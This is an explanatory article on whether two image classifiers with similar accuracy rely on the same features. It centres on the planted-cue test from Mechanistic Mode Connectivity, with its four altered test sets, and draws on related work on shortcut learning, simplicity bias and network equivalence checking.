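# Testing whether two trained networks rely on the same features with counterfactual datasets and shortcut cues

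## Why equal accuracy does not show that two networks use the same features

An image classifier assigns a label, such as "bird" or "truck", to a picture. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and developers usually judge them by test accuracy, the share of unseen pictures they label correctly. Two networks with the same accuracy can still rely on different features, one on the shape of the object and the other on the scenery behind it. To tell such networks apart, an experimenter can create a counterfactual dataset by changing one attribute in every test picture and leaving everything else as it was, then compare how the two networks' accuracies change.

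In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained two networks of the same design (ResNet-50, a standard image classifier) to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They made the pictures by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appeared in front of an ocean or lake and 95% of the landbirds in front of a forest. On test pictures, weighted to match the training mix, one network scored 93.8% and the other 93.2%. But when they scored the four combinations of bird and background separately, the first network's lowest accuracy was 6.7% and the second's was 86.0%.

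The average hides the difference because birds on the wrong background carry only 5% of the weight. A classifier that used only the background would score 95%, and the first network is close to that. For at least one of the two kinds of bird, changing the background turns most of its correct answers into wrong ones. The second network mostly keeps its answer, though the background may still influence it somewhat, since its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background is seven points below its average. The first network was trained to minimise the average error, and the second to minimise the error on whichever combination was worst.

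### What training and testing measure

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes the pixel values of a picture and uses the parameters to compute a score for each possible label. Training is the search for good parameter values, using examples with known labels and a loss, which is a number that grows as the network's outputs depart from those labels. The usual procedure, gradient descent, computes which way to move each parameter to reduce the loss, moves them all a little, and repeats this many times. Stochastic gradient descent uses a small random batch of examples at each step. A minimiser is a parameter setting at which the loss on the training data is close to zero.

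A network could reach low loss by memorising its training examples, so developers set aside a random part of the data before training and measure accuracy on that part, the test set. Because the split is random, both parts follow the same distribution, and the test set is called independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Testing on it detects memorisation well but cannot detect reliance on a misleading pattern found throughout the data, because that pattern also helps the network on the test pictures.

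*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a toy experiment in which a network had to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or location. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when location no longer indicated the answer, so it had learned the location rule. It could do so because it was fully connected, with a separate weight for every pixel. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the picture, could not have learned this rule.

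### Many networks fit the same data

The training data of stars and moons did not specify which of the three rules the network was meant to learn. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has many solutions and gives no basis for choosing among them.

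One of their examples is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average time D for which a patient stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Case counts from those weeks determine only that difference, so a high β with a short D fits them as well as a lower β with a long D. However, these settings can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. Which setting the fitting procedure returns depends on its starting value of D.

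Large networks have far more parameters, and these start at random values. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy on ordinary test pictures was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. The copies also differed on ordinary pictures, which their accuracy figures didn't show because accuracy measures how many answers are correct, not which ones. On average, two copies gave different answers for 16% of the ImageNet test pictures and 51% of the pictures in ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

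D'Amour and colleagues compared ten classifiers that detect diabetic eye disease from photographs and differed only in the random starting point of their last training stage. The classifiers' scores varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the classifiers showed nearly the same relation between confidence and error on the four familiar camera types, but clearly different relations on the fifth.

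A network may also depend on an unwanted attribute because that attribute carries real information. Doctors mark suspicious skin lesions with surgical ink, and their judgement may rest on things the photograph does not show. On such data, the most accurate possible classifier has to use the ink. D'Amour and colleagues point out that this conflict between accuracy and avoiding the unwanted attribute would give identically trained networks the same defects. It therefore cannot explain why the 50 copies of ResNet-50 behaved differently.

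### Shortcuts and simplicity bias

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In one of their examples, a network recognised cows on grass but missed them on a beach. In another, a network detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

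Researchers have not settled on one formal definition of a shortcut. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find three in use: a feature that works on i.i.d. data but fails when the data shift, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that tiny adversarial changes can disrupt. For comparing two networks, the word "cue" is enough, meaning an attribute of the input that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about.

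Underspecification explains why a network may end up relying on a cue, but not why this happens so often. The usual explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient training to settle on simple rules. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with white swans and bears. Colour alone separates them except for polar bears, while shape would separate them almost perfectly but takes a more complicated rule. For its artificial datasets, the paper defines the simplicity of a feature as the smallest number of straight pieces needed to build a boundary that classifies as well as that feature allows.

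One experiment used images made by stacking two pictures, either a handwritten zero with a car or a handwritten one with a truck, so that either half was enough to predict the label. Shuffling the digits among the test images reduced performance to chance, while shuffling the vehicles did not change it. The networks had relied on the simpler digits and ignored the vehicles completely. On purely synthetic data, networks still relied on the simplest feature even when it predicted the label less well than the complex ones.

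Two properties of a feature therefore affect whether a network relies on it. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), following earlier work by Hermann and colleagues, calls them predictivity and availability. For a task with two labels, predictivity is the fraction of examples in which the feature points to the correct label. It was 0.95 for the backgrounds in the bird pictures. Availability is how easily a network can extract and use the feature, and it has no agreed formula. A network can rely on the background instead of the bird's shape because the background is more available, even if it is less predictive.

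Shah and colleagues designed their datasets to bring the bias out, and it is less extreme on photographs. The 6.7% figure for Sagawa and colleagues' network, which relied on the background, came from a short training run. When they trained with the same objective until the network fitted every example, the figure was 60.0%. This agrees with Li and colleagues' results on coloured handwritten digits, where the network learned the colour quickly and came to rely mainly on the digit only later. That network relied more on colour when the pictures contained random noise and less when the training batches were smaller.

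The features a network learns also depend on the amount of training data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, where the goal is to minimize the combined length of the rule's description and the description of the data it leaves unexplained. A crude cue takes little to describe, but its errors add up as examples accumulate, and at some point a more complicated rule gives a shorter total. More data can thus rule out trivial shortcuts. But if the unreliable cue is itself complex, a smaller dataset can keep the network from learning it.

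### The test and its origin

To find out whether two trained networks with similar accuracy rely on the same features, an experimenter can plant a cue, such as a small coloured box whose position in the picture depends on the label, and test whether each network uses it. The experimenter makes four copies of the test set: one keeps the box, one removes it, one moves it to a random position, and one keeps it but replaces the picture behind it with a different one. A network that relies on the box fails when the box moves and still gives the box's label when the picture behind it changes. A network that recognises the object still succeeds when the box moves, but its answer changes with the picture. Two networks count as mechanistically similar if the same changes leave their performance intact, even if their internal computations differ.

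The test comes from *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow, Dick, Krueger and Tanaka, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2023), which examines the loss landscape, the surface formed by treating each parameter setting as a point and its loss as the height there. Earlier studies had found that simple paths of low loss connect the minimisers that training reaches. Lubana and colleagues objected that these studies had ignored what the networks at the two ends relied on. Simplicity bias makes networks trained on the same data likely to share their preferences, so the simple paths might exist only between similar networks. To find out, the researchers used planted cues to produce pairs of networks that relied on different attributes, and altered test sets to confirm that they did.

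Developers often try to stop a network from relying on a shortcut by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset without the shortcut. Lubana and colleagues also wanted to know whether this changes what the network relies on. They found that it can fail to, and they proposed a different training method intended to make that change.

### When a new model replaces an old one

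The same doubt arises whenever developers replace a model with a retrained, updated or compressed version. An update can raise the overall score while making some previously correct answers wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studies these "negative flips" in language models. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a similar finding by Dutta and colleagues on quantisation, a form of compression that stores a network's numbers with fewer bits. Between 5% and 13.6% of a language model's answers switched between right and wrong, while accuracy fell by less than 2%. Counts like these show that behaviour has changed, but not which attribute of the input is responsible.

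Studies that control the attribute reveal more about which features a network uses. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues, 2025) quantised ten models that match pictures with text. In 8.5% of the evaluations at 8 bits, both accuracy and calibration (the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy) improved. The study also tested the models on photographs of animals in natural and counter-intuitive settings. Simple quantisation widened the relative accuracy gap between the two settings by 2.6 percentage points at 8 bits and by 12.5 points with 4-bit weights, which suggests heavier reliance on backgrounds. A method that rotates the network's internal signals before rounding them avoided this increase at 8 and 6 bits, but not at 4.

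Another way to compress a model is distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) distilled teachers that had been trained to avoid relying on shortcuts. The students generally gave the same answers as their teachers on ordinary data but often gave different answers on data where the shortcut no longer worked. For the smallest students of large teachers, the pattern was reversed. Neither agreement nor disagreement on ordinary data therefore reliably predicts whether a student will match its teacher when the shortcut fails.

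*Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (Abbasi, 2026) measures how much classifiers that infer which web service an encrypted connection belongs to rely on a planted cue. Abbasi added an input with eight possible values that pointed to the correct group of services with 90% probability and was otherwise random. After training, Abbasi scored each model with the cue set to the correct value and again with it set to a wrong one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score fell by 0.103 for the large teacher network, 0.196 for a small student distilled from a teacher, and 0.185 for a student of the same size trained without one. The small networks thus relied on the cue about twice as much as the large one, and distillation made little difference. The measurement covers a single week of traffic and three training runs per model.

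## Planting a cue and making the four test sets

Abbasi could set the planted input to any value because it was separate from the traffic measurements. A photograph has no such separate input, so Lubana and colleagues add the cue to the picture itself, in a way that lets them move or delete the cue later without changing the rest of the photograph.

### A cue with its own control

The construction starts from a simple model of where labelled pictures come from. Behind each picture lies a list of settings, or latent variables, such as the shape of the object and the scenery behind it. If z stands for the whole list, a generating process G turns it into a picture x and a label y:

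(x, y) = G(z)

Lubana and colleagues assume that the latent variables are independent, so the probability of a list is the product of the probabilities of its entries, P(z) = P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(zₘ). They also assume that no two lists produce the same picture, so a picture determines its settings. Someone who could read off the settings behind a picture of a plane could then change only the scenery and run the process again. This would produce a counterfactual picture, with the same plane in front of different scenery.

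Nobody can do this exactly for a real photograph, because its latent variables are unknown. Lubana and colleagues avoid the problem by adding a synthetic latent variable that controls only the cue, such as the position of a small box. They make its value depend on the label during training, so that the cue predicts the class, and can set it to any value for testing. They draw the box on the clean photograph themselves, so they don't need to work out the photograph's own latent variables.

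The box and the photograph are independent only in the sense that either can change without altering the other. In the training data they are strongly correlated because each predicts the label, so a network can reach the right answer using either one.

### The three datasets

The simplest of the three datasets uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as plane, cat and truck. The cue is a box of 3 by 3 pixels, which covers less than 1% of the picture, and its position depends on the class. A network can label these pictures correctly from the box's position alone.

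CIFAR-100 has photographs of the same size but 100 classes, and the colour of its box gives the first digit of the class number while the position gives the second. Class 37, for example, gets the colour for 3 and the position for 7. A network that learned only the positions could narrow the answer to ten classes and, by guessing among them, be right about one time in ten.

In the third dataset, Dominoes, the cue is a second picture. Lubana and colleagues join each CIFAR-10 photograph to an image from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, also in ten classes. They match the pictures by class number, so planes (class 0 in CIFAR-10) are joined to T-shirts (class 0 in Fashion-MNIST). This cue is harder to learn than a box because T-shirts differ from one another and the network has to recognise the type of garment.

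### How much of the training data carries the cue

The experimenter also chooses what share of the training pictures gets a cue. For a share of c%, Lubana and colleagues added a cue to the first c% of the pictures in each class. They used shares of 60, 70, 80 and 90%, and in some experiments 100%.

At 100%, a network can fit the whole training set using only the box, and Lubana and colleagues found that such networks ignored the photographs altogether. At 60%, the box doesn't help with the other 40% of the pictures, so the network must also use something in the photographs to fit those. The share therefore influences whether the trained network uses only the box or the photographs as well.

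None of these training sets contains a box in the wrong position, so following the box never causes a training error. In the waterbird pictures, by contrast, 5% of the birds stood in front of the wrong background, and a network that relied on the background got those training examples wrong. Even at a share of 60%, the training sets with boxes do not determine what the network should do when the box and the photograph conflict. Finding out what it does requires test pictures in which they conflict.

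For comparison, Lubana and colleagues also trained networks on photographs without any cue. They used two standard convolutional designs, ResNet-18 and VGG-13, and made 100 passes through the training data. They did not use data augmentation, the common practice of randomly cropping or mirroring training pictures. Augmenting pictures that already contained the boxes would have shifted the boxes and weakened the link between position and class.

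### Why the cue has to be easy

The method requires a network that relies on the cue, but an experimenter has no direct way to make a network rely on it. Lubana and colleagues therefore exploit simplicity bias. If the cue is much easier to learn than the shapes of planes and cats, ordinary training will favour it.

They tested this reasoning on artificial data in which two attributes both predicted the label perfectly. A single straight boundary was enough to read one attribute, while the other required a boundary with several pieces. After training on both, the network's loss stayed the same on test data where only the simple attribute was predictive, but rose by nearly 19 times its original value where only the complex one was. The network had ignored the complex attribute, although networks trained with only that attribute available learned to rely on it.

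A cue that is easy for a network may be hard for a person, so judging by eye is a poor way to choose one. *Feature blindness*, which compares human and machine object recognition, reports that people relied on global features such as shape or overall colour. They could not learn to classify objects by the location of a patch, even when the experimenters pointed the patch out. Lubana and colleagues instead tracked accuracy on test pictures with and without the cue throughout training, which shows whether the network depends on the cue.

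### Four versions of one test picture

Suppose the box for planes belongs in the top left corner and the box for cats in the bottom right. The experimenter makes four versions of a test photograph of a plane.

In the cue-kept set (C), the plane appears with a box in the top left corner, the position that signals "plane". In the cue-removed set (NC, for "no cue"), the plane appears without a box. In the cue-randomised set (RC), the plane appears with a box in a random position, perhaps the one for cats. The correct answer is "plane" in all three sets, so a network that follows the box will usually be wrong on RC.

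In the image-replaced set (RI, for "randomised image"), the box stays in the top left corner, but another photograph, such as one of a cat, replaces the plane. The correct answer is still "plane" because the scoring is based on the box, so a person who answered "cat" would be marked wrong. A high score on this set therefore means that the network follows the cue, and a developer who wants a network that recognises objects should want a low score.

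In both randomised sets, the label matches the part of the picture that the experimenter didn't change, which is the photograph in the cue-randomised set and the box in the image-replaced set. If the experimenter draws the new boxes and photographs at random from all ten classes, the box and photograph are unrelated in both sets, and the sets differ only in which of the two determines the correct answer.

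*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) used the same logic in an experiment. The training pictures paired each class of CIFAR-10 photographs with one handwritten digit, and the test pictures paired them at random. On the test pictures, the networks chose the class that the digit had been paired with in training around 99% of the time.

Lubana and colleagues' program adds, moves or removes the cue as it loads each picture, rather than storing altered copies. The cue-kept, cue-removed and cue-randomised sets therefore contain the same photographs, so a difference in accuracy between them cannot come from one set having harder photographs.

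### The scores to expect

The table gives the scores of three idealised networks, assuming ten equally common classes and random replacements drawn from all ten. A is the network's accuracy on photographs without a cue.

| What the network uses | Cue-kept (C) | Cue-removed (NC) | Cue-randomised (RC) | Image-replaced (RI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the cue | 100% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Only the image | A | A | A | 10% |
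| Both, trusting the cue when they conflict | 100% | A | 10% | 100% |

Most of the 10% entries follow from a proof in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021). If every combination of attributes is equally common and there are L possible labels, a network whose answers follow one attribute perfectly scores exactly 1/L when the correct answer depends on a different attribute. A randomly placed box matches the photograph one time in ten, so a network that follows the box is right 10% of the time.

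The same holds for the image-only network on the image-replaced set. The class indicated by the box is unrelated to the network's answer and matches it one time in ten, so the network scores 10% however well it recognises objects. A control network trained without cues scored about 10%.

The cue-only network scores 10% on the cue-removed set for another reason. Without a box, its answer no longer depends on anything related to the class. For example, if it always answers "frog", it is right on the 10% of pictures that show frogs.

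The cue-only network and the network that uses both the cue and the photograph score the same on three of the four sets. They differ only on the cue-removed set, where the network that uses both can still use the photograph. The cue-kept set is less informative because all three networks do well on it if A is close to 100%.

The scores on the two randomised sets can add up to at most 110%, apart from chance variation. In 90% of the pictures, the box and the photograph point to different classes, so an answer can match at most one of them. In the other 10%, they point to the same class and one answer can count in both sets, which gives a maximum of 90% + 2 × 10% = 110%. A sum far below this means that the network often gives an answer that matches neither the box nor the photograph.

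These values depend on how the experimenter randomises. If the box always moved to the position of a wrong class, the cue-only network would score 0% on the cue-randomised set. If the replacement photograph always came from a different class, an image-only network could match the box's class only by misclassifying the photograph. With 80% accuracy and errors spread evenly over the other nine classes, it would score about 2% on the image-replaced set.

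With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the 10% entries become 1% if both the colour and the position of the box change. If only the position changes, the colour still gives the first digit of the class number, so a network that uses only the cue is right 10% of the time.

### Conflict and removal in earlier tests

The four sets combine changes that researchers had tried separately. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, put shape and texture in conflict, for example by giving a cat the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 such pictures in 16 categories with style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. All four networks in the study had recognised the original objects and textures.

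People and networks then chose a category for each picture. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time. The preference depended on the training data. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on pictures whose textures they had replaced with the styles of random paintings, it chose the shape 81% of the time.

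Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that such a conflict shows which attribute a network prefers, but that preference may not match how much the network depends on the attribute. They also criticise the pictures because the textures included colours and pieces of outline, and style transfer spread them over the background as well as the object, making texture more prominent than shape.

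Burgert and colleagues instead suppress one attribute at a time and measure how much accuracy remains. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy when a filter smoothed away much of the texture. It kept 83% when they cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall shape. With a 6-by-6 grid, which also breaks up local shapes, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. They conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape.

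Suppression can also mislead, because a shuffled picture looks unlike anything in the training data and a network may fail on it for that reason alone. Geirhos and colleagues turned to conflict pictures partly because of this problem, after networks did badly on silhouettes and edge drawings.

The disagreement explains why a test of cue use should include both images where the cue conflicts with the rest of the picture and images without the cue. A network that uses both the cue and the image looks like it uses only the cue if it is judged only by its answers in a conflict, and only the image if it is judged only by its accuracy without the cue. Removing nine pixels also alters a picture far less than shuffling the whole picture does, but a picture without a box is still unfamiliar to a network that saw a box in every training picture.

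### Exchanging the background

Photographs without a planted cue are harder to alter cleanly. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and fish, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. One version of the test set used backgrounds from a random class, and another used backgrounds from different pictures of the same class as the object.

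The same-class version controls for the traces left by cutting and pasting, which could lower accuracy by themselves. Both versions contain these traces, so the accuracy gap between them isolates the effect of a misleading background. The gap was 6 to 14 percentage points for networks trained on the full ImageNet collection and 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on pictures from the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why the ImageNet networks relied less on backgrounds. They guessed that the finer division into classes or the larger number of pictures might be responsible, but a preliminary check supported neither guess.

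They also trained networks on pictures with the object removed. These networks still classified 40 to 50% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 11% for random guessing. Training on random backgrounds raised accuracy on the random-background test set by 17.3 points but lowered it somewhat on the original photographs.

*Inference Dynamics* (2026) still uses these pictures. It pairs the same-class and random-class versions and keeps a pair only if both show the same object in the same place. For stricter cue removal, it uses the version that shows the object without a natural background. A planted box doesn't require these precautions, because the experimenter already has the clean photograph.

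### Planted cues before the coloured box

The closest forerunner of the box is shiftMNIST, a dataset from *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). In one version, each training picture of a handwritten digit had a single added pixel whose location identified the digit, and the test pictures lacked this pixel. In the other version, each digit had its own type of background texture during training and a random one during testing. A standard ResNet made no errors on the training pictures of either version, but its error rate rose to 73.8% when the pixel was missing and to 87.8% when the textures were random. Guessing would give 90%. The dataset therefore tested removal only with the pixel and randomisation only with the textures.

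Shah and colleagues made Dominoes by joining handwritten digits to pictures of vehicles. They shuffled the digits among the test pictures and kept the labels, which gave a two-class equivalent of the cue-randomised set. Shuffling the vehicles in the same way gave the equivalent of the image-replaced set.

Shah and colleagues also compared the networks' raw scores for each label, which can change even when the final answer does not. Shuffling the vehicles left the distribution of these scores essentially unchanged, even though a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy. Lubana and colleagues used ten classes and pictures of clothing instead of digits in their own version.

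In all these datasets, one attribute was easier or more conspicuous than the others, or the experimenters had chosen it as the cue. Scimeca and colleagues asked which attribute a network adopts when several predict the label equally well. They trained networks on simple drawings with three possible labels, where colour, shape, size and orientation each determined the label. They then tested the networks on all combinations of these attributes and scored the same answers once against each attribute.

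All three network designs had near 100% accuracy when scored by colour. The fully connected network and the vision transformer had 33.3% accuracy on the other attributes, exactly the predicted 1/L. The ResNet also used size, shape and orientation to some extent. The order of preference was largely the same over ten random starting points, and the networks favoured size when colour was no longer available.

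Scimeca and colleagues trained a network to use a less preferred attribute by showing it all combinations of attributes, with labels that followed the less preferred one. No other attribute could then predict the label. Lubana and colleagues obtained their image-based networks more simply, by leaving out the cue.

Scimeca and colleagues repeated the experiment on photographs of faces, where ethnicity, gender and age were equally predictive of the label. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, and least on age. However, these three attributes together did not account for the networks' perfect accuracy on faces where all three agreed. The researchers suspect that the networks also used an unlabelled shortcut, which scoring by known attributes cannot identify.

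## What counts as the same behaviour

The four test sets show how one network responds to each change. To decide whether two networks respond in the same way, an experimenter must also choose one of several standards for what counts as the same.

Suppose one network recognises birds by their shape and another by the background. In the ordinary test pictures, every waterbird appears in front of water and every landbird in front of land. The table lists four standards for counting two networks' behaviour as the same, roughly from strictest to loosest.

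| Standard | What the experimenter compares | Do the shape and background networks meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal outputs | Outputs on every possible input | No |
| Equal predictions | Labels for each picture in a dataset | Yes, on the ordinary test pictures |
| Equal invariances | Responses to changes of one attribute | No |
| Equal accuracy | Share of correct labels in a dataset | Yes, on the ordinary test pictures |

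The test with planted cues treats two networks as behaving the same if they have the same invariances. Equal predictions do not guarantee this, because two networks can give the same label to every ordinary picture and still react differently when the background changes. Networks with the same invariances can also differ in accuracy, for example if both use only shape but one recognises shapes better.

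### Equal outputs on every input

Two networks can have different parameters and still compute the same function. Many networks use units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Since max(0, λa) = λ max(0, a) for any positive λ, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it doesn't change the network's output. Reordering the units of a layer along with their connections doesn't change it either. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) identifies other parameter changes that preserve the function, which arise only when several layers follow one another. For one family of networks with two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output), the paper describes all the parameter settings that give the same function, apart from exceptional cases.

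A difference in weights therefore doesn't prove a difference in behaviour, and a checker has to look for an input on which the outputs differ. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) expresses this search as a logical formula. For two networks f and f′, the formula is

y = f(x) and y′ = f′(x) and y ≠ y′

A program called an SMT solver then searches for values that satisfy the formula's logical and arithmetic conditions. If it finds them, x is an input on which the networks differ. If it proves that none exist, the networks are equivalent.

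The difficulty of checking whether two networks compute the same function depends on the number of hidden layers. With one hidden layer, each unit bends the function along a flat boundary, and it is quick to check whether the bends of the two networks cancel. With two or more, the problem is coNP-complete, as *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) explains, so no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case.

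The proof turns a logic puzzle with n yes-or-no variables into a network with n inputs. If the puzzle has no solution, the network outputs zero everywhere. If it has one, the network's output is positive in a small region around that solution. A fast method for deciding whether this network equals one that always outputs zero would therefore give a fast method for solving any such puzzle. A puzzle with 50 variables has about a quadrillion possible answers.

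Researchers have also defined looser versions of equivalence over a region X of inputs:

ε-equivalence: ‖f₁(x) − f₂(x)‖ < ε for every x in X

Top-1 equivalence: f₁ and f₂ give the same label to every x in X

ε-equivalence allows small numerical differences, but a small difference can change the label when two labels have nearly equal scores. Neither version makes the worst case easier. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, proved that checking ε-equivalence is coNP-complete, and Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, proved the same for Top-1 equivalence.

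The 2024 paper also presents a tool, VeryDiff, that tracks the difference between two networks from layer to layer. The researchers compared small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, which had five inputs and five hidden layers of 50 units, with pruned copies, which had some units removed. With two minutes per question, VeryDiff settled 303 of 306 questions about ε-equivalence, proving equivalence in 150 and finding a counterexample in 153. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units, it settled 414 of 701. Each digit question covered only small variations of a single picture.

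Even a perfect checker would rarely find that a network and its pruned copy give the same top label throughout a large region (Top-1 equivalence), because pruning always changes some behaviour. Teuber, Kern and colleagues therefore propose requiring the same label only where the original network's confidence exceeds a threshold. The weights of separately trained networks usually differ far more than those of a network and its pruned copy, so a method that exploits small weight differences is less useful for comparing them.

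Much larger models can be checked when both sides have the same weights. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares two programs that run the same language model by matching their calculations step by step. The tool detected 10 of 13 known bugs and 8 previously unreported issues. Some of its matching rules are supported by random trials instead of proof. Two separately trained networks can't be compared this way because they have no shared calculation to match.

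Requiring two image classifiers to agree on every input is also unnecessary. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out that most combinations of pixels are meaningless noise, so how a network labels them doesn't matter. It suggests requiring agreement only on images that resemble those in a chosen set, such as slightly brighter or darker copies.

Comparing the two networks' labels on a finite dataset is much easier than comparing them on every possible picture, but it cannot distinguish the shape network from the background network if every bird appears in front of its usual background. Telling them apart requires pictures of birds in front of unusual backgrounds.

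### Invariance and mechanistic similarity

Lubana and colleagues build their definition on the list of settings z = (z₁, …, zₘ) behind each picture. A unit intervention Aᵢ sets entry i to a chosen value α and leaves the others alone. In slightly simplified notation:

Aᵢ(z; α) = (z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁, α, zᵢ₊₁, …, zₘ)

To get the counterfactual version x′ of a picture x, one recovers the settings behind x, changes entry i and generates the picture again. If G_X is the part of the generating process that produces the picture, then

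x′ = G_X(Aᵢ(G_X⁻¹(x); α))

The label stays the same. Let L(θ; D) be the average loss on dataset D of the network with parameters θ, and let Dᵢ,α be the dataset in which every picture has setting i changed to α. The network is invariant to Aᵢ if

L(θ; D) = average over α of L(θ; Dᵢ,α)

The formula means that giving every picture a random value of the attribute does not change the average loss. Lubana and colleagues' wording is slightly looser, requiring only that the loss does not increase.

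Finally, I(θ) is the set of interventions to which the network is invariant, out of a list that the experimenter has drawn up. Two networks are mechanistically similar if

I(θ₁) = I(θ₂)

For the two bird classifiers, the list contains a change of shape and a change of background. The next table shows the classifiers' error rates, assuming that waterbirds and landbirds are equally common and that a random shape or background is equally likely to be either kind. It also includes two hypothetical networks that use both attributes.

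| The network answers "waterbird" if | Original pictures | Random background | Random shape | Invariant to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the shape is a waterbird's | 0% | 0% | 50% | background |
| the background is water | 0% | 50% | 0% | shape |
| both are true | 0% | 25% | 25% | neither |
| at least one is true | 0% | 25% | 25% | neither |

The shape network is invariant only to changes in the background, and the background network is invariant only to changes in the shape. Because their sets of invariances differ, the two networks are mechanistically dissimilar, even though both label every original picture correctly. In the column for random shapes, the label still refers to the original bird, much as the labels in the image-replaced set match the box.

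The word "mechanistically" can mislead because Lubana and colleagues' definition concerns only how a network responds to altered inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms.

### Why single changes are not enough

Ten attributes can be changed in 1,023 combinations, but Lubana and colleagues argue that it isn't necessary to test them all. They state in Proposition 1 that a network invariant to each of two unit interventions is also invariant to both together, and that a network sensitive to either one is also sensitive to the combination.

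The proof of the first half has two steps. Take a network that is invariant to shape and background, and a picture in which both have changed. Because the network is invariant to shape, it gives this picture the same output as one in which only the background has changed. Because it is invariant to background, it gives that picture the same output as the original:

f(both changed) = f = f(original)

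The argument requires the output to stay the same for each individual picture. It also requires that invariance to shape still holds after a picture's background has changed. But the definition compares only average losses, and only for changes made to pictures in the original dataset. Lubana and colleagues' experiments also measure average performance.

A small counterexample, not from their paper, shows that the difference matters. Suppose pictures of planes and cats contain three cues: a box, a coloured border and a stripe. Each cue has one version for planes and one for cats, and in the dataset all three always match the label. A network picks the class that at least two of the cues indicate.

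If an experimenter randomises only the box, only the border or only the stripe, the other two cues outvote it, so the network makes no errors and is invariant to each of these changes. If the experimenter randomises the box and the border together, each is wrong half the time, and both are wrong in a quarter of the pictures, where they outvote the stripe and the network gives the wrong answer. If all three cues are random, the network is wrong half the time.

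The proof fails at its first step. In the original pictures, changing the box never changes the answer because the other two cues, the border and the stripe, agree. When the border is wrong, it cancels the stripe, so the box determines the answer.

The network is then invariant to every change on the list, even though it labels every picture correctly using only the attributes on the list. The same problem affects comparisons between networks. Suppose the pictures contain six cues that all match the label, and one network takes the majority vote of three of them while another takes the majority vote of the other three. Both are invariant to each of the six single changes, so they count as mechanistically similar under the definition, although they share no cues. Randomising one network's three cues together would reduce it to guessing and leave the other unaffected.

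Proposition 1 holds for a network without errors if the dataset contains every combination of settings. Every altered picture is then already in the dataset, so the network's invariance applies to it. The dataset would contain all these combinations if the settings were independent, as Lubana and colleagues assume. But a cue that predicts the label is not independent of the object in the picture, and planting one removes most of the combinations.

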